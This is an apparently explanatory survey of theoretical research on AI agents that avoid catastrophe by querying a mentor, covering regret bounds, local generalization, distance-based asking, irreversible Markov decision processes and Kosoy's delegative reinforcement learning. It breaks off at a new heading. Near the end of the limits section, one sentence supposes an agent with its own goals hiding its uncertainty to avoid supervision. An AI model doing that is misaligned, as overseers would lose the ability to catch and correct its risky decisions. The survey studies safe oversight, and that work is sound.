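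Small risks accumulate quickly when payoffs are multiplied across rounds. An agent with a payoff of 0.99999 in each of a million rounds has about a 0.000045 chance of surviving them all. A single payoff of 0 makes the product 0, however well the agent does in other rounds. A catastrophe here is any irreparable harm, so the model covers a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle as well as larger disasters.

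The mentor answers before the agent acts, but the agent never observes a payoff. Plaut and colleagues justify this by pointing out that people see only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was. A driver who runs a red light and gets home safely doesn't find out whether the risk was 1% or 20%. A close call may give some indication of the risk, but the model leaves that out, so the agent can learn only from the mentor.

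Regret compares the agent with the mentor on the same inputs:

regret = ln(mentor's chance of survival) − ln(agent's chance of survival)

The agent's chance of survival is therefore the mentor's multiplied by exp(−regret). With a regret of 0.01, the agent is 99% as likely to survive as the mentor, and with a regret of 0.69, it is half as likely.

The simpler definition of regret, the difference between the two chances, is misleading if the mentor is imperfect. If the mentor's payoff is 0.99999 in every round, the mentor survives a million rounds with probability 0.000045, so even an agent that is certain to fail has a regret of only 0.000045. If regret is instead the difference between the logarithms of the two chances, that agent's regret is infinite. The logarithmic definition requires the mentor's payoffs to stay above some positive minimum. Plaut and colleagues argue that this minimum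 should be close to 1 in high-stakes applications, and that people should perhaps avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

They also consider ordinary additive regret, the sum of the differences between the mentor's payoffs and the agent's. If the mentor is at least as safe as the agent in every round, additive regret is never larger than logarithmic regret, and the two are nearly equal when all payoffs are close to 1.

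### Sublinear regret is not enough

Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe. A bound on the agent's expected regret then guarantees an average chance of survival of at least exp(−bound).

| Bound on total regret | Survival guaranteed for T = 10,000 | Survival guaranteed for T = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| √T | 4 × 10^(−44) | about 10^(−434) |
| ln T | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| T^(−1/4) | 90% | 97% |

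A regret of √T, the usual goal in online prediction, is useless as a guarantee of survival, and the guarantee weakens as the number of rounds T grows. Even a regret of ln T, far better than most learners achieve, guarantees only a 1/T chance of survival. For the guarantee to approach the mentor's own safety, total regret must be subconstant, meaning that it goes to zero as T grows. The average regret per round must therefore fall faster than 1/T.

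Regret against an optimal mentor can't shrink during a game, because it is a sum of terms that are never negative. Plaut and colleagues explain in their later paper on irreversible dynamics that it only has to be smaller in games with a longer horizon T. An agent that faces a longer game can be more careful from the start, and its total risk falls if the risk of each mistake shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows. For example, it might make √T mistakes but set its rules so that each one carries a risk of only T^(−3/4). Over 10,000 rounds, that is 100 mistakes with a risk of 0.001 each, for a total of 0.1. Over a million rounds, it is 1,000 mistakes with a risk of about 0.00003 each, for a total of about 0.03.

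### Local generalization

To keep the risk of each mistake small without asking in every round, the agent has to be able to rely on what the mentor did in similar situations. Write m(x) for the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, y) for the payoff of action y for that input. Local generalization means that for any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

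Both payoffs on the left are for the current input x. One is the payoff of what the mentor would do for x, and the other is the payoff of copying what the mentor would do for x′. The payoff function may change from round to round, but the inequality must hold in every round.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with X-rays. If it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot, it is probably also safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. If L were 0.02 per millimeter, copying the decision would add at most 0.002 to the risk.

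The assumption allows the mentor to treat the two spots differently. A mentor with a cut-off at 3.05 mm ignores the smaller spot and refers the larger, and the assumption still holds if ignoring the 3.1 mm spot is only slightly riskier than referring it. The assumption fails if the risk jumps at the cut-off. Plaut and colleagues respond that a good encoding of the inputs would then place the two spots far apart, since they are not really similar. They add that the agent needs only the distances between inputs, not the encoding itself. However, the distances must still reflect the jump in risk, which may be hard to arrange for a risk that nobody has noticed yet.

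Local generalization follows from a more common assumption, Lipschitz continuity, if the mentor always takes the safest action. Lipschitz continuity means that the payoff of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance. The mentor's action for x′ is the best one there, and moving from x′ to x can lower its payoff by at most L times the distance and raise the payoff of any other action by at most the same amount, so local generalization holds with the constant 2L.

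### A mentor whose answers don't carry over

Even with local generalization, a sublinear number of queries is not enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent with such a budget, worst-case regret is at least of order

L × √(T/(B + 1))

and so grows without limit as T increases. They use inputs between 0 and 1, two possible actions and L of at most 1. The environment works as follows:

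1. Divide the interval [0,1] into f sections of equal width. Every input is an independent uniform draw from the interval.
2. For each section, toss a fair coin before the game to decide which action is right everywhere in that section. The mentor knows all the results.
3. Give the right action a payoff of 1. Give the wrong action a payoff of 1 − L × (distance from the input to the nearest edge of its section).

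This makes wrong actions as harmful as local generalization permits. If the mentor acts differently for some other input, that input lies in another section, so it is at least as far away as the nearest edge. Both actions are perfectly safe at the edges, so the payoffs don't jump whether or not the right action switches there, and the coin tosses can therefore be independent.

A wrong action has a risk of L/(2f) in the middle of a section and L/(4f) on average. A query reveals the coin toss for one section and nothing about the others. In a section where the agent has never asked, it can only guess, and it is wrong half the time. It also can't learn from its wrong guesses, because it never sees payoffs. If the agent has asked in only a small share of the sections, its regret is therefore about

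T/2 × L/(4f) = LT/(8f)

When there are fewer sections, each wrong guess is more dangerous, but the agent can more easily ask about all of them. With f = B, an agent could ask once in each section and never make a mistake. With f = T, a sublinear budget leaves nearly all sections unknown, but regret is only L/8 however long the game lasts. For L = 1, the agent would still survive with probability 88%.

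Plaut and colleagues choose a number in between, f = √(BT). It is larger than B and smaller than T by the same factor, √(T/B), which grows without limit if B is sublinear. The share of sections with a query is then at most √(B/T), which goes to zero, and regret is about

LT/(8√(BT)) = (L/8) × √(T/B)

The theorem uses B + 1 instead of B so that it also covers an agent that never asks. The calculation averages over all the coin tosses, so at least one pattern of right actions must be at least as bad as the average, and that pattern gives the worst-case bound.

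The adversary here is weak, since it fixes the pattern before the game and doesn't react to the agent. The inputs are also as smooth as possible, the payoff function is the same in every round, and the mentor is never wrong. A cleverer agent wouldn't do better, because its queries contain no information about the remaining sections.

### A million rounds with a perfectly safe mentor

For T = 1,000,000 and L = 1, the estimate LT/(8f) gives these values:

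| Queries B | Sections f | Average risk of a wrong guess | Regret | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 12.5 | 4 in a million |
| 1,000 | 31,600 | 1 in 126,000 | 4.0 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1.25 | 29% |

With 10,000 queries, the agent makes about 500,000 wrong guesses. Each has an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 400,000. These risks add up to 1.25, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about exp(−1.25), or 0.29. In an ordinary prediction problem, a total regret of 1.25 over a million rounds would be excellent.

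The estimate treats all sections as unknown. With 10,000 queries, the agent may know the right action in up to a tenth of the sections, which raises its chance of survival to about a third. The formal proof uses a constant of 1/256 instead of 1/8 because its bounds must hold with high probability and it counts only inputs near the middle of a section. At this horizon, it proves only that regret is at least 0.04 for 10,000 queries and 0.4 for 100. The order of growth is the same with either constant, but 1/8 is the realistic one for the average over the coin tosses.

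On the other hand, √(BT) sections are not the most damaging choice. Allowing for the sections where the agent has asked, regret is about

LT/(8f) × (1 − B/f)

This is largest at f = 2B, where it equals LT/(32B). For a million rounds, the value is about 3 with 10,000 queries and about 310 with 100. The theorem's bound therefore shows that regret grows without limit, but it understates the harm when the budget is small.

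Plaut and colleagues show as a corollary that, even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe, any agent that makes a sublinear number of queries has a worst-case chance of survival that goes to zero as T grows. The proof uses the fact that a product of terms of the form 1 − risk is at most exp(−sum of the risks), which goes to zero as the total risk grows without limit.

The chance of survival can decline slowly. An agent that makes T^(3/4) queries asks in about one round in 32 over a million rounds, and its estimated chance of survival is about 50%. Over a trillion rounds, it asks in one round in a thousand, and its chance falls to about 2%. An agent can avoid the corollary's conclusion only if it keeps asking in a fixed share of the rounds, which means it never becomes self-sufficient.

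### The proof needs an unlimited policy class

The mentor in this construction may follow any of 2^f policies, one for each pattern of correct actions across the f sections. These policies shatter the midpoints of the sections, so their VC dimension is f. Since f grows with T, the VC and Littlestone dimensions are both unbounded.

The theorem therefore doesn't apply if the mentor's policy comes from a fixed class of finite dimension. With a threshold mentor, for example, a single referral at a spot size of 0.5 shows what the mentor would do in half of the sections. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm with subconstant regret and sublinear queries for classes of finite VC dimension with smooth inputs, and for classes of finite Littlestone dimension with any inputs.

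The environment also changes with the horizon, and the theorem describes agents that must be ready for more finely divided patterns in longer games. If the pattern were fixed with, say, 1,000 sections, an agent that knew where the edges were could ask once in each section and have no regret, even over a trillion rounds.

The result's importance in a particular application also depends on L, because regret is proportional to L. With L = 0.001, the estimate for 10,000 queries falls from 1.25 to 0.00125, and the agent has a 99.9% chance of surviving a million rounds. The bound still grows without limit, but it takes many more rounds to become alarming.

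### A simple class without local generalization

A finite VC dimension alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove a companion theorem for mentors that take action 1 inside some interval and action 0 everywhere else. These policies have a VC dimension of only 2, and the inputs are again independent uniform draws. Without local generalization, any agent that makes a sublinear number of queries still has regret that goes to infinity.

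The adversary again divides [0,1] into f = √(BT) sections and secretly picks one at random. The mentor takes action 1 in that section and action 0 in all others. Matching the mentor pays 1 and any other action pays 0, so a single mistake guarantees catastrophe.

With a million rounds and a hard cap of 10,000 queries, there are 100,000 sections, and the agent's queries hit the secret one with a probability of at most 10%. About ten inputs fall in that section during the game, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000. If the agent hasn't found the section, it has two options for inputs in places where it has never asked:

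- It can always take action 0, which is fatal as soon as an input falls in the secret section.
- It can take action 1 at some point, which is fatal unless it happens to have picked the secret section. The chance of that is at most about 1 in 90,000.

Either way, the agent's chance of survival is at most about 10%. With 100 queries, it is at most about 1%. As T grows, the share of sections that a sublinear budget covers goes to zero, so the upper bound on survival does too.

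Local generalization makes the same secret section almost harmless. With L = 1 and 100,000 sections, a wrong action there has an average risk of at most 1 in 400,000. An agent that always takes action 0 and never queries the mentor makes about ten such mistakes, for a total risk of at most about 0.000025. The danger in the companion theorem comes from rare inputs where the risk jumps from 0 to 1, while in the main theorem it comes from a very large number of slightly risky guesses.

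### Without a mentor

An agent without a mentor can still be cautious if it has a safe way to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the agent sees a noisy version of this reward only when it commits. The reward for committing is positive at the most familiar input, the origin, and changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

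Liaw and Plaut show that an agent that always commits in the first round, as many standard algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret. The possible loss grows with an input's distance from the origin, so this happens if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite.

Caution doesn't help if every input is unfamiliar. Suppose there are T = 1,000 rounds, L = 1, and every input lies at distance T from the origin. Committing might earn 1 in every round or lose 999 in every round, and the agent can't tell which without trying. If it never commits, it may miss a total reward of 1,000, but committing even once may lose 999. If the two cases are equally likely, the agent's expected regret is at least about 500 whatever it does, so regret is linear in T.

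Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm with sublinear regret for independent inputs from any fixed distribution. It commits only within a trusted region around the origin, and only where it hasn't yet found committing to be harmful. The region grows with the horizon, so the algorithm allows larger single losses in longer games. Subconstant regret instead requires the risk of each mistake to shrink as the game gets longer.

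## Avoiding catastrophe by asking in unfamiliar situations

In 2025, Plaut and colleagues designed an agent for mentors whose policies belong to a class of finite dimension. The agent asks the mentor whenever a situation is too different from those it has already asked about. Their more general version, published in a journal in 2026, needs fewer queries and also covers environments in which the agent's actions have lasting effects.

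### The algorithm

The agent has a default learner and a memory. The default learner can be any method that learns to predict the mentor's actions from randomly timed queries, such as Hedge with a biased coin. The memory holds inputs that were unfamiliar when they came up, together with the mentor's answers. Each round goes as follows:

1. The default learner proposes an action for the current input.
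2. The agent looks in its memory for the nearest input where the mentor took that same action.
3. If that input is more than ε away, or there is none, the agent asks the mentor, copies the answer and stores it.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action.
5. In every round, familiar or not, the agent also tosses a coin that lands heads with probability k/T. On heads, it asks the mentor (unless it already has) and trains the default learner on the answer.

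Step 2 ignores inputs where the mentor took a different action, because local generalization limits the harm of copying an action only if the mentor took that action on a nearby input.

Suppose the inputs are spot sizes between 0 and 1, the mentor refers patients whose spot size is 0.36 or more, and ε is 0.1. The default learner starts with a cut-off of 0.60, which is too high.

| Round | Spot size | Proposal | Nearest stored input with that action | What the agent does |
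| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | send home | none | asks, sends home, stores the answer |
| 2 | 0.70 | refer | none | asks, refers, stores the answer |
| 3 | 0.33 | send home | 0.30, distance 0.03 | sends home, correctly |
| 4 | 0.55 | send home | 0.30, distance 0.25 | asks, refers, stores the answer |
| 5 | 0.38 | send home | 0.30, distance 0.08 | sends home, wrongly |
| 6 | 0.39 | send home | 0.30, distance 0.09 | sends home, wrongly, but the coin lands heads |
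| 7 | 0.57 | refer | 0.55, distance 0.02 | refers, correctly |

The distance check catches the default learner's mistake in round 4 but misses the one in round 5, because that spot is close to one that the mentor did send home. That closeness also limits how dangerous the mistake can be. If L is 0.1, the mistake in round 5 adds at most 0.008 to the risk.

The coin toss in round 6 corrects the default learner, which lowers its cut-off to 0.39 or less. In the 2026 version, the agent still sends this patient home, because it uses the answer only for training. Copying the answer would be safer and wouldn't weaken any of the bounds. The default learner could also have been corrected in round 4, but it ignores answers from unfamiliar rounds unless the coin lands heads, because those rounds are not a fair sample of the inputs.

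### Mistakes, their cost and the extra queries

The proof bounds three quantities separately.

The default learner limits the number of mistakes, meaning rounds in which its proposal differs from the mentor's action. With k random checks and smooth inputs, the reduction from full feedback to random queries gives an expected number of mistakes M of order

(T/k) × (d ln k + 1/σ)

where d is the VC dimension and σ the smoothness. The adversary reacts to what the agent does, which may differ from what the default learner proposed. The bound still holds, because it covers every adversary, including one that works out the agent's actions from the proposals.

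The threshold limits the cost of each mistake. If the agent follows a wrong proposal, the mentor took that action for some stored input at most ε away, so by local generalization the payoff is at most Lε lower than the mentor's. Total additive regret is therefore at most

L × ε × M

The bound on logarithmic regret is the same, divided by the lowest payoff that can occur.

A packing argument limits the extra queries, since only so many points more than ε apart fit into a bounded space. It can't be applied directly to all stored inputs, because some can be much closer together than ε. Suppose that, right after round 4, a spot of size 0.551 arrives and the default learner again proposes sending the patient home. The nearest stored input with that action is still 0.30, so the agent asks again and stores a second referral only 0.001 away from the first.

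This can happen only when the default learner is wrong, so the proof counts the two cases separately:

- If the proposal was wrong, the query is one of the M mistakes.
- If the proposal was right, the input must be more than ε from every earlier input of this kind with the same mentor action. Otherwise, the agent would have found the earlier one in its memory and wouldn't have asked.

If all inputs lie within distance D of each other in n dimensions, the second case happens at most on the order of (D/ε)^n times for each action. The expected number of queries is therefore at most k + M plus a term of order (D/ε)^n.

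### Why the agent needs both parts

For threshold functions with uniform inputs, T = 1,000,000 and n = 1, the 2026 paper's settings are about 31,600 random checks and a distance threshold of 0.001. With the constants from the proof, the default learner makes at most about 750 mistakes, each of which could be fatal if it acted alone. An agent that had only the memory, and copied the nearest stored answer whenever one lay within 0.001, would risk at most 0.001L per round, but it could do so in every round, for a total of up to 1,000L. An agent with both the learner and the memory risks at most about 750 × 0.001L, or 0.75L, in total.

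Unfamiliar inputs require few queries in one dimension. At most 1,000 points between 0 and 1 can all be more than 0.001 from each other, so with two actions the learner makes at most 2,000 such queries, plus up to 750 for mistakes. The total is about 34,400 queries, over 90% of them random checks.

If L is 1, a regret of 0.75L guarantees only a 47% chance of survival with a perfectly safe mentor. For a trillion rounds, the same calculation gives a regret of 0.04L, which guarantees a 96% chance, and the agent asks in only about 0.1% of rounds.

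For thresholds with random inputs, asking only when the remaining policies disagree takes far fewer queries than the distance-based agent makes, but for some classes of low VC dimension it requires a query in every round. The distance-based agent makes a sublinear number of queries for all of these classes because it can tolerate mistakes on familiar inputs.

### The bounds of 2025 and 2026

The two papers choose k and ε as powers of T. Leaving out constants, logarithms, d, σ and D, their bounds are:

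| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Threshold on distance | T^(−2/(2n+1)) | T^(−1/(n+1)) |
| Mistakes | T^(1/(2n+1)) | T^(1/(2n+2)) |
| Regret | L × T^(−1/(2n+1)) | L × T^(−1/(2n+2)) |

In both versions, regret is subconstant and the number of queries is sublinear for every n.

The saving in queries comes from a better bound on mistakes. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues took their default learner from Russo and colleagues' work on best-action queries. Its bound for k queries is of order T²/k² and holds even if no policy is always right. The 2026 paper gets a bound of order T/k by using the fact that the class contains the mentor's own policy, which always predicts the mentor's action correctly. With a million rounds and 31,600 random checks, T²/k² is about 1,000 and T/k is about 32.

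The older bound would not support the 2026 settings. It would allow T^(1/(n+1)) mistakes, each of which could add as much as L × T^(−1/(n+1)) to the regret, so the regret bound would stay at a constant times L. The usual regret of order √T would also be too weak once the inputs have two dimensions. The threshold then has to stay above T^(−1/2), because otherwise the agent might ask about T unfamiliar inputs. If each of √T mistakes adds that much regret, the total is again at least a constant.

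The 2026 regret bound shrinks slightly more slowly than the 2025 bound. For n = 1 and a million rounds, it is 0.03L, compared with 0.01L for the 2025 bound. The difference comes from the 2026 paper's choice of threshold, not from its new bound on mistakes, which would allow a smaller threshold with the same order of queries.

For T = 1,000,000, with constants dropped, the published settings give these values:

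| Dimensions n | Queries, 2025 | Queries, 2026 | Threshold ε, 2026 | Regret, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100,000 | 31,600 | 0.001 | 0.03L |
| 2 | 251,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.1L |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 | 0.28 | 0.5L |

With ten dimensions, the agent asks in more than half of the rounds and still has a much higher regret than in one dimension.

When there are more than two actions, both papers use one copy of the algorithm per action, and each copy predicts whether the mentor would take its action. The regret and query bounds then grow in proportion to the number of actions.

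### Thresholds against a full adversary

The main theorems cover fully adversarial inputs only if the Littlestone dimension is finite, which rules out thresholds. Using a separate algorithm, Plaut and colleagues show that this adversary is much less harmful under local generalization. The halving attack places inputs ever closer to the mentor's cut-off, where a wrong action does almost no damage.

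The algorithm divides the input range into g buckets of equal width. It queries the mentor the first time an input lands in a bucket and copies that answer for later inputs there. After T/g rounds in one bucket, it splits the bucket in half and queries again in each half. Mistakes can happen only in buckets that contain a cut-off, and each split halves the loss from those mistakes.

If the mentor's policy divides the range into at most K segments, each with a single action, and the inputs lie between 0 and 1, then

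regret ≤ 2LKT/g²

queries ≤ 5g

For thresholds, K = 2. With a million rounds and g = 10,000, regret is at most 0.04L and the learner makes at most 50,000 queries, whatever inputs the adversary picks. The general algorithm's figure of 0.75L was for uniform inputs, a much easier case.

This algorithm works only for one-dimensional inputs, and the agent must know how situations translate into numbers. The 2025 paper leaves open whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against a full adversary under local generalization.

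### Actions with lasting effects

So far, the agent and the mentor have faced the same inputs. In a Markov decision process, the input is a state of the environment, and the agent's action affects which state comes next. The agent also receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each round, and must collect reward as well as avoid disaster. The 2025 paper ended with an open question, which the 2026 paper resolves by proving that an agent can keep both its regret and its queries sublinear in such an environment, even when some actions are irreversible and it gets only one attempt.

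Regret now compares two separate runs of T rounds from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent:

regret = (mentor's expected total reward in the mentor's run) − (agent's expected total reward in the agent's run)

If the agent falls into a trap and the mentor wouldn't have, it pays for this in every remaining round.

Plaut and colleagues split this regret in two by asking what the mentor's actions would have earned in the states the agent reached:

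- State-based regret is the mentor's reward in the mentor's states minus the reward the mentor's actions would have earned in the agent's states. It measures how much worse the agent's situation has become.
- Action-based regret is the reward the mentor's actions would have earned in the agent's states minus the agent's own reward. It measures how badly the agent acts in the situation it is in.

If the agent enters a trap in the first round and every action there earns 0, its action-based regret is zero from then on, and the whole loss is state-based.

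The bound on state-based regret reuses the catastrophe guarantee. The proof picks an arbitrary set of states for each round and defines the payoff of an action as the probability that the next state falls in that round's set. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behavior doesn't depend on the sets, and the guarantee holds for every choice of sets at once. If R is the bound on additive regret, all the agent's wrong actions together can therefore change the probability of being in any given set of states by at most R. With R = 0.03, for example, the agent is at most three percentage points more likely than the mentor to be in a trap in any given round.

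Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, this difference costs the agent at most R per round on average, or TR over the whole game. Action-based regret is at most M, because the agent loses at most 1 each time it acts differently from the mentor. Altogether,

regret ≤ M + TR

This explains why the catastrophe guarantee has to be subconstant. If R were a constant, TR would grow in proportion to T. With the 2026 bound, R is of order L × T^(−1/(2n+2)), so the regret in reward is of order

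L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

This has the same exponent as the number of queries. The algorithm doesn't change, and any other algorithm with a subconstant bound on additive regret would have sublinear regret in reward in the same way.

In the one-dimensional example with a million rounds, M is about 750 and R is 0.75L. For L = 1, the agent could lose three quarters of all possible reward, so the theorem guarantees little at that horizon. For L = 0.01, it loses at most about 8,300, or 0.8%.

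Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite state spaces in which the agent can recover from any error. So with a mentor, irreversible errors don't worsen this rate. Earlier guarantees for agents that ask for help in environments with irreversible dynamics assumed a finite number of states, and their regret bounds grew linearly with that number.

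Prior knowledge can also take the place of a mentor. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) studies finite environments in which the agent may enter a region it can never leave, like a robot that descends a slope too steep to climb back up. Its learner knows in advance which states can follow each action, but not how likely they are. It uses this knowledge to identify regions where it can stay indefinitely and explore safely. This is practical when someone can list the possible transitions, but an agent in an infinite state space may never see the same state twice.

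Local generalization is a more demanding assumption in a Markov decision process. Copying the mentor's action from a state at distance x must change the probability of any set of next states by at most Lx. If transitions are deterministic, switching between two actions that lead to different states changes some probability from 0 to 1, even if those states are nearly identical. The assumption therefore fails wherever the mentor switches between two such actions. The theorem suits environments with enough randomness that slightly different actions give similar probabilities over next states. Smoothness also becomes a condition on the environment, because the transitions now generate the inputs.

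### How serious the limits are

Plaut and colleagues write that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The most obvious reason is the curse of dimensionality. Under the 2026 exponent, the share of rounds with a query falls to 1% only after about 10^8 rounds for n = 1, 10^12 for n = 2 and 10^44 for n = 10.

The cause is that neighborhoods in high-dimensional spaces are tiny. With ten dimensions and a million rounds, the threshold is 0.28, and a ball of that radius fills only about nine millionths of the unit cube. The agent would need more than 110,000 stored answers to make the whole cube familiar. In one dimension, 500 are enough, even with a much smaller threshold of 0.001.

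One reply is that an initial set of recorded mentor decisions would save the agent from covering the whole space with queries. The packing argument also counts only inputs that occur, so the agent may need far fewer stored answers if real situations vary in only a few ways. The regret bound for Liaw and Plaut's agent, which abstains and has no mentor, also depends exponentially on n.

The algorithm also assumes that the agent can perfectly measure how far the current input is from the nearest relevant one in its memory, though the agent doesn't need to know L. Moderate errors would do limited damage. If every measured distance were within a factor of two of the true one, the bound on regret would double and the packing bound would grow by a factor of 2^n. Mistaking a single dangerous input for a familiar one would be much worse, because nothing would then limit the loss.

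Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports that several established detectors did no better than asking at random in a video game where the agent had learned the wrong goal. Only the position of a small coin had changed in the game, and Plaut suspects that this is subtler than the changes such detectors usually face. Even a detector that notices most changes may not measure distance in the way local generalization requires.

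A third limit is that the agent must know a policy class that contains the mentor's policy. This assumption is standard, but the guarantee depends heavily on it. If every policy in the class differs from the mentor's on at least 1% of the inputs, the default learner makes about 10,000 mistakes or more in a million rounds. Each mistake can add up to 0.001L to the regret, so the bound rises from 0.75L to at least 10L, and it grows with T. The agent must also be able to observe the full state. If it can't see something that matters to the mentor, two very different situations may look identical.

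The heavy computation is probably easier to fix. The default learner replaces the infinite class with a finite set of representative policies and updates each one's weight after every random check. For a million rounds, this set can contain up to 41 million policies if d = 1 and about 10^38 if d = 5. Researchers have found ways to avoid such large sets in ordinary online prediction, and the authors hope to adapt them. The practical method that Voitovych and colleagues published in October 2026 doesn't yet solve the problem, because its proved regret is of order √T.

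Both papers also assume that the agent knows the horizon T. The standard doubling trick, which they cite as a way to remove this assumption, only partly does so for subconstant regret. Cumulative regret against an optimal mentor can't decrease during a game, so it can't go to zero for an agent that doesn't know when the game ends. With doubling, the regret shrinks from one epoch to the next and the total stays below a constant. In one dimension, that constant is about six times the bound for the first epoch, ignoring logarithms. The agent can make the constant small by starting with a long epoch, during which it asks more often. When regret is measured in reward, a constant chance of ending up in a trap still makes it linear.

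Finally, the mentor's policy must stay the same throughout the game, although the payoffs may change. If a hospital adopts new guidelines halfway through, the agent's memory will hold outdated answers, and apart from random checks, the agent won't ask again about inputs it classifies as familiar. An agent that is told about each change could clear its memory and retrain its default learner. For c successive policies, its bounds on mistakes and on queries about unfamiliar inputs would be about c times as large, while the number of random checks would stay the same. An agent that isn't told would detect the change only through its random checks, and the published algorithm has no rule for responding to it.

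The mentor must also be available and answer before the agent acts. Plaut acknowledges that people may be too slow and suggests that the agent do nothing, or follow some safe fallback, until help arrives. If there are too few mentors for the number of agents, Plaut says nobody should deploy an agent in a high-stakes setting without at least partial supervision. Plaut also concedes that an agent with goals of its own might hide its uncertainty to avoid being supervised. The theorems exclude this possibility by assuming that the agent follows the algorithm.

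## Bayesian agents that defer to a mentor

Plaut and colleagues' distance-based agent has to know which situations are alike. A Bayesian agent instead starts with a list of hypotheses about how its environment works and how the mentor acts, and gives each a probability, called its prior weight. After every observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives the posterior weights. For example, if two hypotheses start with equal weight and the mentor takes an action that has probability 0.8 under one and 0.2 under the other, their posterior weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

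The agent can stop asking the mentor once the candidates it still considers plausible agree closely enough. The guarantees range from a bound on the total number of queries to a query probability that goes to zero at an unknown rate. All the Bayesian results below assume that the truth is among the agent's initial candidates.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's agent acts in an environment with finitely many states and has a list of N hypotheses. Each hypothesis specifies which states follow from which actions, and how often the mentor takes each action in each state. In every round the agent either acts or delegates. When it delegates, the mentor acts in its place and the agent sees the mentor's action.

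The game never ends, but a reward counts γ times as much as the same reward one round earlier, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The weights of all rounds add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as an effective horizon and equals 1,000,000 rounds when γ = 0.999999.

The mentor must meet two conditions in every state:

- The mentor never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, and so never enters a trap.
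- The mentor takes an optimal action with a probability above some minimum p.

Since p can be small, the mentor may be mediocre. If all actions are safe, even a mentor who picks them at random meets both conditions. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so the agent has to learn to do better than its mentor. An agent that always delegated to the random mentor would have linear regret.

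It works in intervals of fixed length:

1. At the start of an interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to the posterior weights and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. In each round, it checks the planned action against all surviving hypotheses. If the mentor might take this action under every one of them, the agent takes it.
3. If the mentor would never take the action under at least one of them, the agent delegates.
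4. It updates the weights using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's action.
5. It permanently discards every hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η. If this includes the one it was following, it takes any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and delegates when there is none.

Suppose a rescue robot reaches a fork with three corridors and has three hypotheses.

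| Hypothesis | Corridors the mentor might take | Best corridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | left, middle | left |
| 2 | left, right | right |
| 3 | left, middle | middle |

If the robot draws hypothesis 2, it plans to go right. The mentor would never go right under hypotheses 1 and 3, so the robot delegates. The mentor goes down the middle, which rules out hypothesis 2. From then on, the robot can try the left and middle corridors without help to find out which is better, so it needs the mentor only to learn what is safe.

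As long as the agent has not ruled out the true hypothesis, it takes only actions that the mentor might really take, so it never enters a trap. This requires the true hypothesis to give fatal actions a probability of exactly zero, because the check does not exclude actions that the mentor takes only rarely.

The agent delegates only when the surviving hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so each delegation reduces its uncertainty. Kosoy shows that the average reduction is at least of order ηp. The initial uncertainty is ln N, so the agent delegates at most on the order of ln N/(ηp) times. Lowering the threshold η raises this limit, but it also reduces the risk that misleading observations lead the agent to discard the true hypothesis. That risk is at most about ηN. For N = 100 and p = 0.1, ignoring constants, a threshold of 0.001 gives at most about 46,000 delegations and a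 10% risk. With a threshold of 0.0001, the limits are about 460,000 delegations and a 1% risk.

Kosoy sets η proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4). The number of delegations grows like 1/η, so it is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). An agent that discards the true hypothesis may lose nearly all its reward. This risk adds about η/(1 − γ) to the regret, so total regret is of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4). With an effective horizon of a million rounds, that is about 32 delegations and a regret of 31,600, or 3% of the attainable reward.

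These figures leave out the number of hypotheses, which matters much more than the horizon. The full delegation bound contains the factor N^(3/2) × (ln N)^(3/4), and the regret bound contains N^(3/2) × (ln N)^(1/4). For an effective horizon of a million rounds, they give the following values:

| Hypotheses N | Delegations | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 68 | 82,000 |
| 10 | 1,870 | 1.2 million |
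| 100 | 99,400 | 46 million |
| 1,000 | 4.3 million | 1.6 billion |

The values omit an unspecified constant and factors for the number of actions, the loss from non-fatal errors and p. Regret can't exceed a million here, so unless the constant is small, the regret bound guarantees nothing even with ten hypotheses.

The delegation bound isn't a cap either. If M is the table's number of delegations and r is the table's regret divided by the effective horizon, Kosoy's theorem has the form

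probability of more than K delegations ≤ constant × (r + M/K)

With two hypotheses and a constant of 1, the agent delegates more than 680 times with probability at most 18%. Eight of those percentage points remain however large K is, because they cover the case in which the agent has discarded the true hypothesis and might keep delegating forever. With ten hypotheses, r is above 1, so the theorem gives no bound on delegations at this horizon. r falls to 0.1 only at an effective horizon of about 23 billion rounds. M is then about 23,000, or one delegation per million rounds, so the result is strong for very long games with few hypotheses.

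Much of the factor N^(3/2) comes from requiring the bound to hold for every hypothesis on the list. If the true hypothesis is drawn uniformly from the list, the average bounds are smaller by a factor of N. With 100 hypotheses, the average bounds are about 990 delegations and a regret of 463,000. Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the number of states and actions.

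### The pessimistic agent

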